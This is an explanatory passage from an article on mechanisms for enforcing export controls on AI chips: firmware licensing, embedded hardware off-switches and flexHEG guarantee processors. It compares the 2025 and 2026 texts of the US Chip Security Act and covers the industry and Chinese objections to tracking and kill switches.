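| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Keep out altered firmware, and older firmware without the restriction | High |
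| Permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change | Record used licenses and hold the chip's identifier | High, unless the chip requests a license at every start |
| Attestation of the minimum firmware version and of license use | Show the regulator that the chip can't go back to insecure firmware and that the owner isn't stockpiling licenses | Medium |
| Several usage meters | Expose tampering with one of them | Medium |
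| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Let inspectors find physical attacks, or destroy the chip during one | Medium |

Nvidia's product brief suggests that the H100 has the features ranked high. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. The work would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware wouldn't have to recognize what kind of program was running.

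The design relies completely on the GPU's firmware, which verifies the license, keeps the meter and stops the chip. One exploitable bug in that firmware could therefore remove the restriction from every chip that accepts the flawed release. Petrie leaves open how the firmware would stop the chip, and says defenses against disabling the stop will depend on the implementation. This gap is serious on an Nvidia GPU because the GSP has no documented role in running each calculation.

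### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed having hardware, rather than firmware, decide whether a chip can operate. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each is a small circuit that does an essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops working without recent authorization. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, not just one, without damaging the working circuits beside them.

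Each block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number. The chip passes this number to its owner, who sends it to an authorizer. The authorizer signs a license for that number. The block verifies the signature using a public key wired into the circuit, raises its allowance, and then reduces it by one for every operation.

As in attestation, the fresh random number keeps an operator from reusing an old answer. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, receiving two licenses per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10¹² licenses. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new request matches any of them is

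3.65 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

(Petrie gives 10⁻²⁵, apparently through a slip in the multiplication. Either is negligible.)

The circuits would take up little space. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

This design treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, including the firmware. A processor like the GSP might carry requests out and licenses back, but an operator who fully controlled it could only drop or delay the messages, which would switch off the operator's own chip. The flawed signature checks, leaked firmware keys and rollbacks that threaten a limit enforced by firmware would not help the operator here.

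Physical attacks would also be harder. Inducing a fault in one check is unreliable, and an attacker would have to do so in thousands of separate circuits, which could run their checks at random times. Cutting and rewiring the blocks with an ion beam would take thousands of edits per chip, on circuits with features smaller than most such tools can resolve.

However, because the blocks are copies of one circuit, a logical flaw that lets an operator fool one may let them fool all 10,000. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret. To forge the next license, they would have to guess about 25 bits, which would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or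 about a year at one attempt per second.

The authorizer's private key, which is kept outside the chip, is also a single point of failure. Anyone who stole it could unlock every chip built with the matching public key, and nobody could replace the public key in a finished chip. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. Losing the private key would be about as bad as theft, since no chip that depends on it could get another license.

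### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, have a wider purpose than export control. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want AI developers to be able to prove how they have used their chips, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing the model. In their design, a "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering.

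How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. If the aim is only to verify past use, the enclosure has to show signs of tampering, so that an operator can't open large numbers of devices without an inspector finding out. If the rules must also restrict an operator who no longer cares about being found out, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can extract its keys or bypass the processor. A location limit on smuggled chips would need this stronger enclosure.

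Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock" design, in which the guarantee processor sits directly in the path of the chip's data, perhaps in a modified network adapter. Its security then doesn't depend on anything inside the AI chip. If an operator replaced the GPU's firmware, the processor would still control that data.

The guarantee processor also has updatable firmware, however, so the problems of signatures, bugs and old versions apply to it too. They should be easier to manage there because the processor would be designed for security, and the plans call for open-source hardware that outsiders can inspect. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it.

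According to Petrie and Aarne, the reason to settle for firmware alone is that it is much faster to deploy, but it depends on whatever security the chip already has. For example, voltage faults can defeat the signature check on an unprotected chip. Independent auditors would also find it harder to check new firmware on a proprietary chip than to check a purpose-built processor.

Adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting a processor to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily. A self-destructing enclosure has to tolerate ordinary maintenance, since each false alarm could ruin an expensive accelerator.

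| | Offline licensing | Embedded off-switches | flexHEG with an interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the limit | GPU firmware | Thousands of circuits in the GPU | A separate processor and its enclosure |
| Trust in the GPU's firmware | Complete | None | None |
| Use on chips already sold | Yes, if the owner installs it | No | Perhaps, by retrofitting |
| What would defeat it | One exploitable firmware bug | A stolen authorization key, or a flaw that the blocks share | A breach of the enclosure, or a bug in the guarantee processor |

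### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is considering something much milder than any of these designs. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Both define a chip security mechanism as one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The resemblance weakens after that:

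| Provision | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism for reliably verifying whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Reports of tampering | Compulsory for holders of export licenses | Optional for the Commerce Department to require |
| Estimate of what circumvention would cost at scale | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three |
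| Study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips | Included | Dropped |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | Nothing directs the department to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness |

The 2026 text would let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections, statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce. If the department accepted inspections or company statements, a firm could comply without any of its GPUs answering a challenge, and an operator would have no reason to tamper with a location check.

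Under the 2025 version of the reporting rule, a license holder had to report promptly on obtaining credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to, including by disabling, spoofing or circumventing the check. The 2026 text lets the department choose whether to require reports, but the possible rule has a lower threshold. It would apply whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. A license holder could therefore have to report a chip that has stopped responding because of an unplugged cable, even without credible information about tampering.

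The estimate of circumvention costs survived the revision, and it may be the most useful part of the bill for judging a firmware check. What matters to a smuggler is the cost per chip:

Cost per chip = D ÷ N + c

D is the one-time cost of developing the attack, N the number of chips and c the cost of applying it to each one. Suppose an operator spends $10 million finding a firmware bug. If software can exploit the bug, c is almost zero, and the attack costs about $1,000 per chip across 10,000 GPUs. Petrie's off-switches are meant to withstand a secret project costing about $1 billion. That comes to $100,000 per chip across 10,000 chips, more than a typical data center GPU sells for. Across 100,000 chips, roughly the number thought to have reached China illegally in 2024, it comes to $10,000 per chip, which a well-funded buyer might pay.

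The estimate would arrive up to a year after the main requirement takes effect. When the department chooses its first mechanisms, it would have an analysis of what they cost to implement but might not have one of what they cost to defeat.

The 2026 text also does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. It would not ban such requirements either, and it separately preserves the department's other enforcement powers. But because the law would not require embedded off-switches or an interlock, any pings would in practice have to rely on the firmware protections that Nvidia's chips already have, and the chips would keep running if the pings went unanswered.

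The bill covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, so it would probably not require a mechanism on the gaming cards that the Tsinghua team connected for AI training or the RTX 4090s that Chinese workshops rebuild with 48 GB of memory.

On November 10, 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described the bill as one of three chip measures that could be added to the defense bill Congress passes every year. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3.

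Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and congressional leaders expected to release the whole package within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passage on December 4, but its final wording could still differ from the June text.

### The dispute over mandates

The sponsors present the bill as a way to sell more chips as well as catch smugglers. In the 2025 U.S. Senate text, they argue that security mechanisms would allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, said at the December hearing that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The argument about sales is strongest for a country like Malaysia, where a regulator might otherwise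 refuse a sale because it can't check what happens to the chips afterward.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

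Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only public witness to those conversations, but the account is plausible given the demonstration on an H100 and the location estimates in Fleet Intelligence. The association's statement could also be true. Measuring the distance to a cooperative customer's GPU is clearly feasible, but nobody has tested whether such a check would hold up against thousands of uncooperative owners, and people who call the check "feasible" or "infeasible" rarely say which case they mean. Infeasibility is also a weak objection to the 2026 text, which would accept inspections as well.

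Others think the bill requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, correctly points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an operator could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait.

Nvidia objects most strongly to kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them or backdoors into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Many security engineers share this worry because attackers could target the code that can stop a chip, and a single flaw could affect hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. Congress has partly accepted this concern. Both versions of the bill would require the department to study whether anti-tampering methods introduce new vulnerabilities,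 and the House version would also require it to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks.

The objection is stronger against some designs than others. If chips obeyed a remote "off" command, anyone who stole the command key could shut down every chip they could reach. Petrie's designs have no such command. Chips stop when their permission runs out, so a thief with the signing key could keep them running but could not turn them off. Honest customers could still lose the use of their chips if an attack on the authorizer's servers, a lost key, a long network failure or a bug in the meter left data centers without licenses. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. This reduces the risk of an outage without removing it, and each extra day a license lasts also gives a smuggler another day of computing.

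A check that only reports the chip's location can't cause such an outage, though a flaw in its code could still let an intruder into the firmware. Only some of the arguments against kill switches therefore apply to location checks, but public debate often treats the two as one proposal.

Chinese officials have objected to both. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three measures to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

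The Chinese government has an obvious interest in discrediting American export controls, but a buyer in any country could reasonably ask what closed firmware does besides answering pings. Nvidia could answer much of that question by publishing the source code of a small location check, so that outsiders could rebuild it and compare its hash with the attested one.

Publication would not settle the matter for offline licensing, because the buyer is right to fear that a foreign government could stop the chips by declining to renew their licenses. The licenses exist to give it that power. Petrie mentions a possible compromise in which a chip accepts a license once, say, two-thirds of the approved regulators have signed it, so that no single government could switch off everyone's chips by refusing to sign. That might suit an international treaty on AI, but the United States is unlikely to share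 the decision with the Chinese government under a rule meant to keep the chips out of China.
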